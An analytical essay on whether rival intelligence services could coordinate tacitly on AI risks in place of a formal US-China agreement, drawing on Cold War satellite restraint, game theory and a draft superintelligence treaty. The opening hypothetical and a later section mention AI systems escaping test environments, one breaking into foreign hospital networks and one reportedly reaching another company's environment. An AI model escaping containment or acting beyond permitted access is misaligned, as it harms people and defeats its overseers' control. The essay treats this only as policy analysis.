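# Tacit Coordination Between Rival Intelligence Services as a Substitute for Formal AI Agreements

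## What tacit coordination is and what it would replace

Tacit coordination happens when rivals adjust their conduct to each other and expect the pattern to continue, without a stated agreement. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union limited some nuclear dangers partly in this way and partly through secret conversations between their intelligence services. The United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), have signed no treaty on it, and the question now is whether they could limit some of its dangers in similar ways.

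Suppose an AI system being tested in a Chinese laboratory escapes its test environment and starts breaking into computer networks abroad, including some in American hospitals. Analysts in Washington can see the intrusions but cannot tell whether they are an accident or an attack. No treaty obliges Beijing to explain. Chinese diplomats know little and need approval for everything they say, and an American ambassador who asks in public will probably get a denial. But the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) can speak privately and frankly with a counterpart in Beijing. Could the two contain the danger, and could such understandings replace a treaty? Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify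 using it or what each side would tell the other.

### Steps of formality

Arrangements between rivals differ in how much the parties say to each other and put in writing. In strictly tacit coordination, they say nothing. Through the later 1960s, for example, neither superpower attacked the other's spy satellites, although no document forbade it. Each could see the other holding off, and each had satellites of its own to lose. Such restraint requires no public concession. But each side has to infer the rule from the other's behaviour, and the two may infer different rules.

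A quiet channel is a secret or unannounced line on which rival governments or services talk explicitly. The Christian Science Monitor's *Kushner flap* gives an example from January 1969, when Henry Kissinger, an adviser to the incoming president Richard Nixon, talked with Boris Sedov, a Soviet intelligence officer working undercover in Washington as a journalist. Once two officials have discussed a limit, their coordination is, strictly speaking, no longer tacit, even if it stays secret. A channel also doesn't commit either side to anything. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in the American and Chinese talks on AI, the endorsement of two presidents yields "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies exist that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through.

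A non-binding arrangement is one step up, a stated or written understanding that creates no legal obligation. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either government could abandon that position without breaking any law, although it would lose some credibility.

A formal agreement is a published, written commitment between states. In American practice, it may be a treaty, which needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, or a lesser legal instrument that a president can conclude alone. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is an example of the first kind. The 1963 memorandum that set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the 1972 accord on incidents at sea are examples of the second. Leaders used the hotline and navies ran the accord, and both arrangements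 were written down and signed, so neither is evidence of what intelligence services can achieve or of what rivals can achieve without a written agreement.

Arrangements also move between these steps. The 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences made the tacit restraint over satellites explicit. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means", the satellites and sensors a state uses to check what a rival is doing. In that case, at least, tacit coordination came before a formal agreement rather than replacing it.

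### Intelligence services and why rivals talk to them

An intelligence service exists mainly to steal secrets and make sense of them. *Covert Action Reconsidered* (2019), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, separates espionage, the clandestine collection of secrets, from covert action, meaning subversion and sabotage. A former CIA officer writing in Just Security lists the agency's core missions as collection, analysis and covert action, which leaves out diplomacy.

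The CIA, a civilian agency, dates from 1947. According to the former officer, its founders kept it separate from the armed forces so that it could assess events without judging its own work. The Soviet Union's KGB combined foreign espionage with secret policing at home. After the Soviet collapse, Russia divided that work, chiefly between the Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) and the Federal Security Service (FSB).

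China's Ministry of State Security resembles the KGB more than the CIA. The government created it in 1983 by merging the police ministry's counter-intelligence department with a Communist Party investigation department, and Greitens (2025), in *Counter-Espionage and State Security*, stresses that it has kept a domestic focus. Greitens cites the historian Calder Walton's figure of 800,000 staff, which rests on one anonymous American official, compared with about 480,000 for the KGB at its height. Analysts also link the ministry to Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American authorities said in 2024 had breached major American telecommunications companies. Shortly before Xi took power, Chinese authorities reportedly broke up a large network of American informants, some of them inside the ministry, and Xi made it an early target of purges. Its officials so have good reason to be wary of speaking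 frankly with the CIA, at least without clear orders from the top.

Rivals that have stopped talking through diplomats may still talk through spies, partly because spies can meet more privately. Diplomatic envoys arrive with entourages and press, whereas a CIA director travels with few companions and no press, and the conversation stays largely confidential. A leader who has taken a hard line in public can therefore explore a compromise without appearing to retreat. The former officer adds that autocrats tend to judge foreign governments by their own. Because their security services outrank their foreign ministries, they assume the CIA is a better-informed and more reliable partner than the State Department. Intelligence services also have their own business to conduct. CEPA's *You Broke It, You Fix It* traces the growth of one such channel to Russia's practice of holding foreigners to exchange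 for its own agents, which gave the services something to negotiate about while relations were otherwise bad.

The clearest recent case with China dates from 2023. In February the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and ordinary communication broke down. William Burns, then CIA director, went to Beijing in May. The secretary of state met Xi in June, and Biden met Xi in November. The former officer credits Burns with helping to bring about the meetings, which is plausible, though both governments may have wanted to resume contact anyway.

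The same writer's account of Libya shows in more detail how such a line works and how it can fail. In 2002 American and Libyan diplomats negotiated over the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, which had killed 270 people. The diplomats met with a mediator, while the CIA officer and Musa Kusa, the head of Libyan intelligence, talked separately and alone. When the negotiation stalled, the officer told Kusa that Washington would concede nothing further. Kusa promised to advise the Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi, accordingly, and the two sides then settled. Kusa later used the same line to offer to give up Libya's chemical weapons and nuclear programme. The CIA's leaders accused their own officer of inventing the offer, and Kusa had to take it to the British. A private message has no public record behind it, so the people who receive it may dismiss it. In an AI incident they might have only hours to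 correct that mistake.

Spy chiefs usually act for their political leaders, so coordination between services is often coordination between leaders who prefer to send messages through spies. *CIA director traveled to Cuba and met with Raul Castro's grandson* (Rodriguez and Tucker, 2026) reported that John Ratcliffe flew to Havana in May 2026 to deliver a message from President Donald Trump. When Ratcliffe visited Moscow that August, the Kremlin's spokesman said the contacts were at the level of the intelligence agencies but that President Vladimir Putin learned of everything immediately, according to PBS NewsHour's *The Kremlin says the CIA director held talks in Moscow* (2026). Even the existence of a direct line can be uncertain. The Kyiv Independent's *US, Russian spy chiefs agree to keep direct line open, Moscow says* reported that the head of Russia's SVR said the two chiefs could call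 each other at any time, but Ratcliffe had not publicly confirmed their conversation.

### AI incidents, model weights and theft

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. Examples include a control system failing and blacking out a city, or a criminal gang using a model to attack a bank. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites a case of unexpected behaviour as a reason for the two powers to keep talking. During testing, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) built by the American company OpenAI reportedly escaped into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. A foreign government that sees only the effects of an incident may not know whether a machine failed or a person directed it, and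 an offer of help is much better suited to a failure than to a deliberate act.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and can try to remove its maker's safeguards, without paying for the training. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars each before long.

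Model theft means taking, without permission, a model's weights or the secrets of how it was made, such as its network design, data selection and training methods. Belfield judged in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal syndicates or disloyal insiders, but stopping a hostile state is harder.

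Distillation means training one model on a stronger model's outputs. It doesn't require a break-in, because the distiller can send many questions to the stronger model through ordinary accounts and train its own model to imitate the answers. The result is an approximation of the stronger model, whereas stealing the weights gives the thief the model itself. People disagree about whether distillation is theft, since the technique is common in the industry and the owner chose to sell the outputs. Two governments could easily promise each other not to commit "model theft" and mean different things by it.

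### What a formal agreement would supply

The fullest draft of a formal AI agreement comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. No government has adopted the text, and its drafters concede that the political will for it does not exist. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, written after official talks in May 2024, argues that the subject is too broad, and the two governments' aims too different, for any single treaty, so they should seek several narrow bargains. The draft is still useful because it shows six functions that informal coordination would have to perform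 in some other way: notification, shared definitions, limits, verification, enforcement and publicity.

Notification means that one party must tell the others about an activity or a danger without waiting for them to find out. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party would report an AI training run in advance if it exceeded 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs. The party would also give inspectors access to the code and data. A party that receives a query about a suspicious activity must acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days, which is half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows but would still be a long wait in the hospital case.

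Shared definitions settle what terms cover before anyone has to rely on them. The draft has twenty, from "training run" to "AI chips", and it defines artificial superintelligence by its ability to plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. The September 2026 announcements show what happens without shared definitions. The White House reported that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", and it promised a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text, which ChinaTechNews set beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has "AI incidents". The two labels may mean the same thing, but neither quoted passage defines an incident.

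Scher and colleagues' draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Some existing models already exceed the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which the drafters estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The draft would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because a fixed limit on computation becomes less effective as methods improve. Rivals can hardly converge on numbers like these by watching each other, so somebody has to propose them.

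Verification is the longest part of the scheme. The drafters would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they need roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster of 100,000 could pass 10²⁴ in under three hours. Large clusters would therefore be monitored, with inspectors on site at first. A party could also request a challenge inspection of a suspect site, which the host would have to open within 24 hours.

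Even if fully implemented, a formal agreement would leave much of the checking to intelligence services. Each challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The drafters expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well, and would forbid each party to interfere with the other's national technical means.

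Enforcement under the draft starts with sanctions, visa bans and the surrender of hardware. As a last resort, the draft permits "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI facilities, and the parties agree in advance not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. Under Belfield's milder alternative, states that failed to meet the standards of an international AI agency could not import advanced chips. The draft's enforcement provisions look weak between the two largest powers, though. A Council finding against China would presumably need China's vote, so the United States would be left to act alone and take the consequences, much as it would with no agreement.

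Quiet arrangements give up publicity from the start. A legislature can debate a published commitment, and other governments can object when one of the parties breaks it. Under the draft, a state that used force would have to issue a public statement, at the outset or as soon as security allowed, naming its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. The head of the coalition's technical body could also publicly release detailed test results if that might reduce the risk of human extinction, though most inspection data would remain confidential.

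## Theory: when rivals can hold to limits without an agreement

Rivals without a treaty face two problems that a treaty would settle. They have to arrive at the same limit, and each needs a reason to keep to it when it could gain by cheating. The economist Thomas Schelling worked on the first problem in the 1950s. Most later theorists have worked on the second, and in their models much depends on how well each side can spy on the other.

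### Limits both sides can recognise

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) begins with people who want the same outcome but cannot talk. Schelling asked respondents where and when they would meet someone in New York City if neither had instructions. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When people had to match a partner on heads or tails, 36 of 42 said heads. Each answer is right only because other people will give it, so a sensible player looks for whatever stands out and expects the partner to do the same. Schelling called such an option a focal point.

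Opponents can use focal points too. In another puzzle, two opposing commanders each had to draw a line dividing the same map without consulting each other. Each wanted as much territory as possible without a fight. Most players drew the line exactly along the river, while the 15 who avoided it drew 14 different lines. A commander who got the worse half had to accept it, because no other line would have occurred to both of them. Schelling called this tacit bargaining, meaning bargaining with little or no communication.

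Extra information can easily stop players from coordinating on a rule more complex than an even split. When two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax bill without talking, most paid in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most went back to an even split. The extra facts were relevant to fairness, but they supported several different formulas.

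Schelling concluded that tacit limits have to differ from the alternatives in kind and not just in degree. His main example is the restraint over poison gas in the Second World War. An enemy can guess a rule of "no gas", but a rule of "some gas" would leave it to guess how much, where and against whom, and it could guess wrongly. In Korea the limit separated atomic weapons from all others, and Schelling thought a tacit limit on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to hold. A side tempted to break such a rule also has to consider that the two sides may not find another one in time.

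Negotiators who can talk run into similar trouble with numbers. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They also disagreed about other things, but they did not even settle on five, the obvious midpoint. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. This limit relied on a difference in kind rather than a number, and it also excluded the tests that would have needed inspectors.

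For AI, this suggests that rivals could more easily recognise a rule such as "no AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons" than a limit on computation. The limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose are at least round numbers. But when Schelling asked 41 people to try to name the same sum of money, 38 named a power of ten, and only 12 chose the most common answer, $1,000,000.

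Focal points also depend on who is looking for them. Schelling's respondents were in New Haven, Connecticut, which he thought might explain why so many chose Grand Central. American and Chinese officials share fewer habits than those respondents did. He called his sample unscientific and didn't estimate how often tacit bargaining succeeds. He found his reasoning less persuasive than the fact that poison gas went unused and the Korean War stayed limited. He advised governments to work out beforehand who would carry messages in a crisis and on whose authority, because twelve hours of confusion over how to make contact might ruin the chance of setting a limit.

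### How misread moves undo restraint

Rivals who are already racing have to slow down together, and each may misread the other's first step. Downs and Rocke, in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, define tacit bargaining as an attempt to influence another state's policy through one's own behaviour instead of diplomatic exchanges. They cite a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin for the United States to temporarily halve its nuclear forces by sending half its missile submarines to the Antarctic and piling 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos. It would then invite the Soviet Union to follow within six weeks. The invitation would have made the plan partly explicit, but Garwin's plan relied mainly on the cuts themselves to persuade the Soviet Union.

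Downs and Rocke simulated gestures of this sort in an arms race where the state making the gesture doesn't know what kind of rival it faces. The rival may keep building whatever happens, which they call Deadlock. It may match the other side's last change. Or it may reciprocate cautiously, answering a cut with a smaller one by setting its next change halfway between the other side's last change and its own.

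Suppose two states each add ten missiles a year, and the first reduces its increase to six. A cautious rival answers with eight, and the two can keep reducing from there. Now suppose each overestimates the other's increases by two. The rival sees eight instead of six, and answers with nine. The first state sees 11 and concludes that its rival answered a concession with an escalation. Downs and Rocke built a perceptual bias into their simulation, and wrote that a "larger bias makes tacit bargaining almost impossible" and that assuming a smaller one would be historically naive.

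Besides intelligence failures, Downs, Rocke and Siverson's *Arms Races and Cooperation* lists strategic misrepresentation, problems of interpretation and problems of control as difficulties. Problems of control matter particularly for AI. If the AI system that attacks the American hospitals escaped by accident, Beijing may have kept every understanding with Washington and still appear to have cheated.

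### A repeated game of restraint

Theorists usually model the second problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. James Fearon notes that theorists have long used a repeated version of the game to represent arms racing, with stable cooperation representing arms control.

Two rivals play the game in every period, say every year. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both cheat, each gets 1. If one cheats alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side multiplies a payoff by d, a number between 0 and 1, for every period it has to wait. If one side cheats alone, the other detects it with probability q, and once that happens both cheat in every later period.

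Cheating once brings 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2 now. If the other side detects it, the cheater gets 1 instead of 3 in every later period. Today that loss is worth 2d + 2d² + 2d³ and so on, which adds up to 2d/(1 − d). Restraint holds if q times this loss is at least as large as the gain:

q ≥ (5 − 3)(1 − d) / (d(3 − 1))

At d = 0.8, the loss from being caught is 8 and the gain from cheating is 2, so q has to be at least 0.25, meaning each service must catch at least one breach in four. If the lone cheater's payoff rises from 5 to 11, the gain also becomes 8 and q has to be 1. Above 11, even certain detection is not enough to deter cheating. Impatience also raises the required q. With the original payoffs and d = 0.5, q again has to be 1. A government that expects the contest to be over soon will have a low d.

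Schelling suggested keeping the temptation small by dividing an exchange into small steps. If two parties each promise to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does too, both may fear paying first. If they pay in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment at a time. Two services could similarly begin by exchanging notes on minor AI accidents, where a broken promise would do little harm.

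The calculation rests on strong assumptions. Each government acts as one person, both know the payoffs, and the payoffs stay the same from year to year. A side whose rival cheats undetected gets 0 without noticing, which is plausible when the rival copies an AI model, because the owner still has the model. The calculation also assumes that both sides learn of a detection at the same moment and that both carry out the punishment, whether that means renewed racing or, in the case of AI, sabotage of the other's projects. Finally, it assumes that the cheater's advantage disappears after one period. This is doubtful for AI. Daley points out that a large enough lead might give the leader a durable and decisive advantage, in which case there may be no later round in which it could be punished.

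The game also contains no false alarms, so neither side ever punishes an innocent rival. Let f be the chance of a false alarm in a period when both hold back, and let q be the chance of an alarm of any kind when one side cheats. With the original payoffs, the requirement becomes

q ≥ (1 − d)/d + 2f

At d = 0.8, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the necessary q from 0.25 to 0.35, because future restraint is worth less to both sides if a mistake may end it anyway. Even when q is high enough, the chance that restraint lasts 20 periods without a false alarm is only about 36%.

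Rivals can protect themselves by punishing for a while and then trying again, but this requires better intelligence than permanent punishment does. Without false alarms and at d = 0.8, a three-period punishment requires q of about 0.51, roughly double the figure for a permanent one. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) analyses a repeated security dilemma, in which each side may arm because it fears the other, and finds that conflict can take the form of spirals, traps or cycles. A mistake therefore need not end restraint for good, but the two sides may keep falling back into conflict.

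### What each side can see without help

Rivals coordinating tacitly have to get q from spies, intercepted communications and satellites. Inspectors can supply some of it under a treaty, but arranging inspections would make the coordination explicit.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models a state that may secretly arm and a rival that watches it. The first state can open itself to monitoring or stay closed, which leaves the rival with only its own intelligence. A deal without monitoring works if and only if that intelligence is good enough relative to the first state's temptation to cheat. The deals in the model are negotiated, but the condition applies at least as strongly when nobody negotiates.

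Letting inspectors in makes cheating easier to detect, but the inspectors may also learn where to aim an attack. Coe and Vaynman find this conflict between transparency and security in three settings that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the building of large warships, which spies could count. They failed to limit armies and airforces, which would have required inspections. During the Cold War, most of the superpowers' agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit in this way than cyber weapons of similar effect, since a warship is large and doesn't resemble anything civilian.

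Their model, too, assumes that detection may miss cheating but never produces a false alarm. Their own case of Iraq included a false alarm. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2002 American intelligence concluded, almost entirely from presumption, that the programmes continued. Iraq was known to be good at concealment, so analysts were not surprised to find no direct evidence. The United States invaded the next year.

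AI is in some respects more like warships than like cyber weapons. Daley argues that computing for large training runs is moderately transparent, because data centres and their power supplies are visible from outside. But the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research or military programmes, and satellite images cannot show which. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, proposes judging any new monitoring technology by its effect on unilateral monitoring, concealment, and a state's ability to demonstrate control over the information it collects. AI tools could improve both monitoring and concealment, so they might raise q for one kind of activity and lower it for another.

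### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

Better information can make restraint easier, but it can have the opposite effect once it becomes public. Soviet pilots fought secretly in the Korean War, and the United States detected them. It kept their involvement secret until it declassified the intelligence about half a century later, according to a Lawfare review of Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars*.

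Carson (2015), in *Facing Off and Saving Face*, treats secrecy as a way to keep a war limited. An open Soviet intervention would have put American leaders under pressure to strike back, and Soviet leaders would then have had to answer. Moscow avoided creating that pressure by hiding its pilots, and Washington's silence showed that it didn't want to widen the war either. In the E-International Relations interview *Austin Carson*, he describes the two as adversaries who "tacitly cooperate in concealing conflict events". The coordination was strictly tacit. Intelligence revealed the pilots, but the governments fighting the war decided to stay silent.

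Carson acknowledges that governments may stay silent for other reasons. Another review, Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars*, quotes him as saying the theory is not a "master cause" of all secrecy in war. A government may hide an intervention because voters oppose the war or because it wants to surprise the enemy. So when two rivals keep the same secret, a historian still has to show that they did so because they feared escalation.

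An American president could use the same method after the attack on the hospitals, withholding the evidence of Chinese origin while Beijing shuts the system down. Secrecy would be harder to keep than in Korea, because the victims and their security contractors would see the intrusions themselves. It could also leave other hospitals without a warning.

Secrecy can also protect a rule that covers many states. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, model a well-informed enforcer that has caught one state breaking a rule and must decide whether to tell another. If told, the second state may learn that violations are common and expect less disgrace for committing one, or it may see the violation as a threat and arm in response. So the enforcer should publicise violations it can probably reverse and hide those it cannot. From declassified American documents, Carnegie and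 Carson conclude that the United States largely followed this pattern with other countries' nuclear programmes. They add that if an enforcer hides too much, others lose confidence that anyone is enforcing the rule.

Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that fear of exposing sources and methods deters states from sharing intelligence about violations. If Washington tells Beijing how it knows about a stolen model, Beijing can find the informant or close the hole in its network. In the repeated game, q must therefore be the probability that a side both detects cheating and is willing to act on it. A service that catches half of all breaches, but acts on only two in five of those for fear of losing its sources, has an effective q of 0.2, which would be too low to sustain restraint at d = 0.8.

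Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international organisation that can receive, protect and act on secret evidence. Two rival services communicating privately have no such body, so each must decide how much evidence to give directly to the service it accuses.

### Two powers against the rest

Washington and Moscow also worked together to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine two older accounts, one in which most states gave up nuclear weapons voluntarily as part of a grand bargain, and another in which the superpowers ran a cartel and coerced the rest. They argue that the bargain and the coercion depend on each other, because some states will comply only under pressure, and the superpowers can sustain that pressure only if those states are few.

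The superpowers also needed each other to enforce nonproliferation. Maddux and Macdonald (2017) explain in *Article Review Forum 68* that collusion let them share the burden of enforcement and kept either from exploiting the other's efforts. If only the United States had pressed its friends to forgo nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union could have gained from their resentment. Coe and Vaynman find support for their theory in data on how the superpowers treated states that failed to join or comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. However, the collusion developed around a formal treaty, so it is not a case of tacit coordination replacing one.

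Scholars disagree about why the superpowers began cooperating against the spread of nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman point to the trouble that newly nuclear allies caused, France for the United States and China for the Soviet Union. In the same forum, the historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that Moscow worried mainly about Germany, and that both superpowers changed course because each had become vulnerable to the other's weapons. If Nuti is right, a shared dislike of new nuclear states was not enough to make them cooperate until each was in direct danger from the other. The United States and China both have reason to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, but by Nuti's argument that common interest may not produce much cooperation.

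The number of powerful states matters too. *Durable Institution Under Fire* notes that more than 30 states have explored getting nuclear weapons and only nine have them, but suggests that this success may be limited to a period with just two superpowers. Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) argues that competition among the United States, Russia and China is now eroding the system.

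### Conditions to test against cases

These arguments yield five conditions under which restraint without an agreement is more likely to last. Each has signs that a historian or an intelligence analyst could look for.

| Condition | Signs that it holds | Signs that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable limit | Both sides stop at the same point without discussing it | Small breaches multiply, or the sides dispute what the limit covers |
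| Observable conduct | Each side finds breaches with its own intelligence, and soon | Discoveries come years late or through a chance defection |
| Repeated dealings | Both expect to face the same choice again | One side expects to win outright or to lose power soon |
| Modest gains from cheating | One breach leaves the balance roughly as it was | One breach gives a lasting lead |
| Few actors | The two rivals can restrain or outlast everyone else | Third parties can do the forbidden thing by themselves |

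The conditions that sustain a tacit limit can change even if the weapons do not. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can push states that relied on informal understandings to adopt a written, lightly monitored agreement as a hedge. If so, a tacit limit may last only as long as each side thinks it can predict the other.

Meeting all five conditions makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. In the repeated game, mutual cheating is also stable at any value of q. A side that expects its rival to cheat gets 1 by cheating and 0 by holding back, so it cheats, and when both sides expect cheating, both prove correct. The numbers are invented. Nobody can measure a government's d, and statistics and experiments are needed to test whether leaders respond to private signals as theorists assume.

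Outward behaviour may also mislead. Downs and Rocke observe that an arms race requires only that each side prefer mutual escalation to disarming alone. A state in Deadlock, which would keep building even if its rival stopped, therefore looks like one that would stop if its rival did. Inaction is equally ambiguous. A superpower that left its rival's spy satellites alone may have been keeping to an unspoken rule, or it may have lacked a good weapon to use against them. To attribute restraint to tacit coordination, a historian needs evidence that each side could have cheated, stood to gain from cheating, and held back because it expected the other to do the same.

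## Unwritten limits on spying: satellites and the safety of officers

The tolerance of spy satellites is probably the clearest case of tacit coordination between the superpowers. It began soon after they clashed over spy planes. In May 1960 Soviet air defences shot down an American U-2 and captured its pilot, Gary Powers. Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control* counts this among several Soviet attempts to stop overflights. That August the United States completed its first successful photographic satellite mission, under the CORONA programme. CORONA did much the same job as the U-2, but the Soviet Union never shot down any of its satellites.

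### From practice to law

Before the United States or the Soviet Union had a satellite, a RAND report predicted that the first American satellites would fly too high to shoot down, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*. Moscow would then be able only to protest, attack ground stations or start a total war. President Dwight Eisenhower's administration planned to launch a scientific satellite first, although a military one would have been ready sooner, so that spy satellites could later follow an accepted precedent.

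The Soviet Union set that precedent itself when it launched Sputnik in 1957. A year earlier, Soviet lawyers had objected to American weather balloons, arguing that a state's sovereignty extends upwards without limit. By that theory, Sputnik trespassed on every country it crossed. Soviet writers therefore looked for a theory that would make Sputnik legal but spying from space illegal, according to a legal study released by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which managed American spy satellites.

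By 1962 each side had photographic satellites and knew that the other did. War on the Rocks adds that neither protested significantly, but this seems inconsistent with events at the United Nations that year, when Soviet diplomats proposed a declaration that would have banned reconnaissance satellites. American officials worked out their response in a secret paper, the CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs*. They thought that openly defending the satellites would force Soviet leaders to react strongly to protect their prestige, so they recommended speaking of "observation of the earth" and avoiding the word "reconnaissance" where possible. Officials would brief allies orally, usually one government at a time, and leave no documents behind.

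The drafters did not want to hide the satellites completely. The United States registered its launches with the United Nations, and covert launches would have undermined its claim that the flights were legal. The drafters expected that the Soviet Union might be able to attack satellites by 1963 and doubted that they could prevent an attempt. They aimed to make an attack politically damaging for the Soviet Union by getting other countries used to the idea that space was free to all. The paper expressly set aside the question of whether to tell Soviet leaders about the satellites in private.

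Soviet objections faded the next year. In the summer of 1963, Cleveland and Meeker told the secretary of state in *Further Approach to Soviets on Outer Space Legal Questions* that a recent Soviet note on satellite launches was hostile but milder on some points than earlier propaganda. They thought the nuclear test ban talks and Moscow's quarrel with China had improved the chances of agreement on space law, though they warned that Soviet policy might not have changed at all. On 13 December the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for space. The Soviet bloc gave up its wording against satellite espionage to secure the declaration, but according to a paper released by the NRO, it seemed to keep its original position in later meetings. Soviet diplomats had stopped insisting on a ban without conceding that the satellites were lawful, probably because under a ban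 the Soviet Union would by then have had to give up its own satellites, though the American memoranda don't establish this.

The United States and the Soviet Union turned the expectation into law through arms control. When talks on strategic weapons opened in November 1969, neither side wanted inspectors on its territory, and American analysts were confident that their satellites would reveal any new missile complex. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* quotes an American account of the talks in December 1970, which described "an implied 'understanding' of non-interference" and a Soviet wish to protect Soviet satellites. The two sides had a similar understanding that neither would deliberately conceal weapons beyond its established building practices. In May 1972 they wrote non-interference into the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive weapons, using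 the phrase "national technical means" to protect the satellites without mentioning them. Majalla reports that every major arms control agreement since, up to the New START treaty of 2010, has included the principle.

Rules that grow out of practice can cause trouble for whoever changes the practice first. In the weeks before the talks opened, American officials considered treating a change in a rival's satellite activity as grounds for a challenge. An air force captain assigned to the NRO pointed out that this could hurt the United States, which was developing a satellite, HEXAGON, with four capsules for returning film to Earth instead of the two on earlier satellites. Soviet radar operators might mistake a satellite releasing several capsules for a missile releasing several warheads, so the first launch would have given Moscow a reason to complain.

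It is unclear whether both sides held back because each expected the other to do so. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union may simply have been unable to hit a satellite. It tested an interceptor in orbit in 1968, so inability explains less of its later restraint. The record from December 1970 is the best evidence of a reciprocal motive, but it is an American reading of Soviet wishes, and by then the arms talks had begun. Restraint was strictly tacit for perhaps six years, between the Soviet retreat at the United Nations and the start of those talks. Spy agencies operated the satellites, but political leaders, diplomats and lawyers managed the restraint. The bargain also covered only observation, which left missile silos unchanged, whereas a spy inside an AI developer's network can steal the model.

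### Gaddis's unwritten rules

The historian John Lewis Gaddis placed this custom within a wider set of unwritten rules in a 1986 essay on why the Cold War had not become a war between the superpowers. He thought that satellites had made a surprise attack much less likely, because each side could now measure the other's forces better than any number of spies could have done. He also listed five rules that he believed the superpowers followed:

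- respect each other's spheres of influence
- avoid direct military confrontation
- use nuclear weapons only as a last resort
- put up with a familiar anomaly, such as West Berlin, rather than risk an unpredictable change
- do not try to undermine the other side's leadership

Gaddis argued that such rules come from custom, precedent and mutual interest. They take time to form and last only while each new generation of leaders finds them useful.

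Gaddis inferred the rules mostly from what the superpowers did, which can mislead. He wrote that direct Soviet-American military involvement never happened in Korea, overlooking the Soviet pilots whose presence both governments concealed. The superpowers seem to have followed a weaker rule than the one he described, which was to avoid open confrontation, and nobody without access to secret files could have told the two rules apart.

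Restraint may also have had nothing to do with the rival. The United States had many opportunities to use nuclear weapons in the decade after 1945, when the Soviet Union could hardly have retaliated. Gaddis suggested that American officials held back more because of moral scruples and concern for public opinion than because they feared escalation. If so, this rule began as one country's habit and became mutual later. His evidence for the rule on leadership is that neither side made a concerted effort to exploit the other's crises, such as Nikita Khrushchev's fall or Watergate, but caution or a lack of good options could also explain this.

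### Officers and their agents

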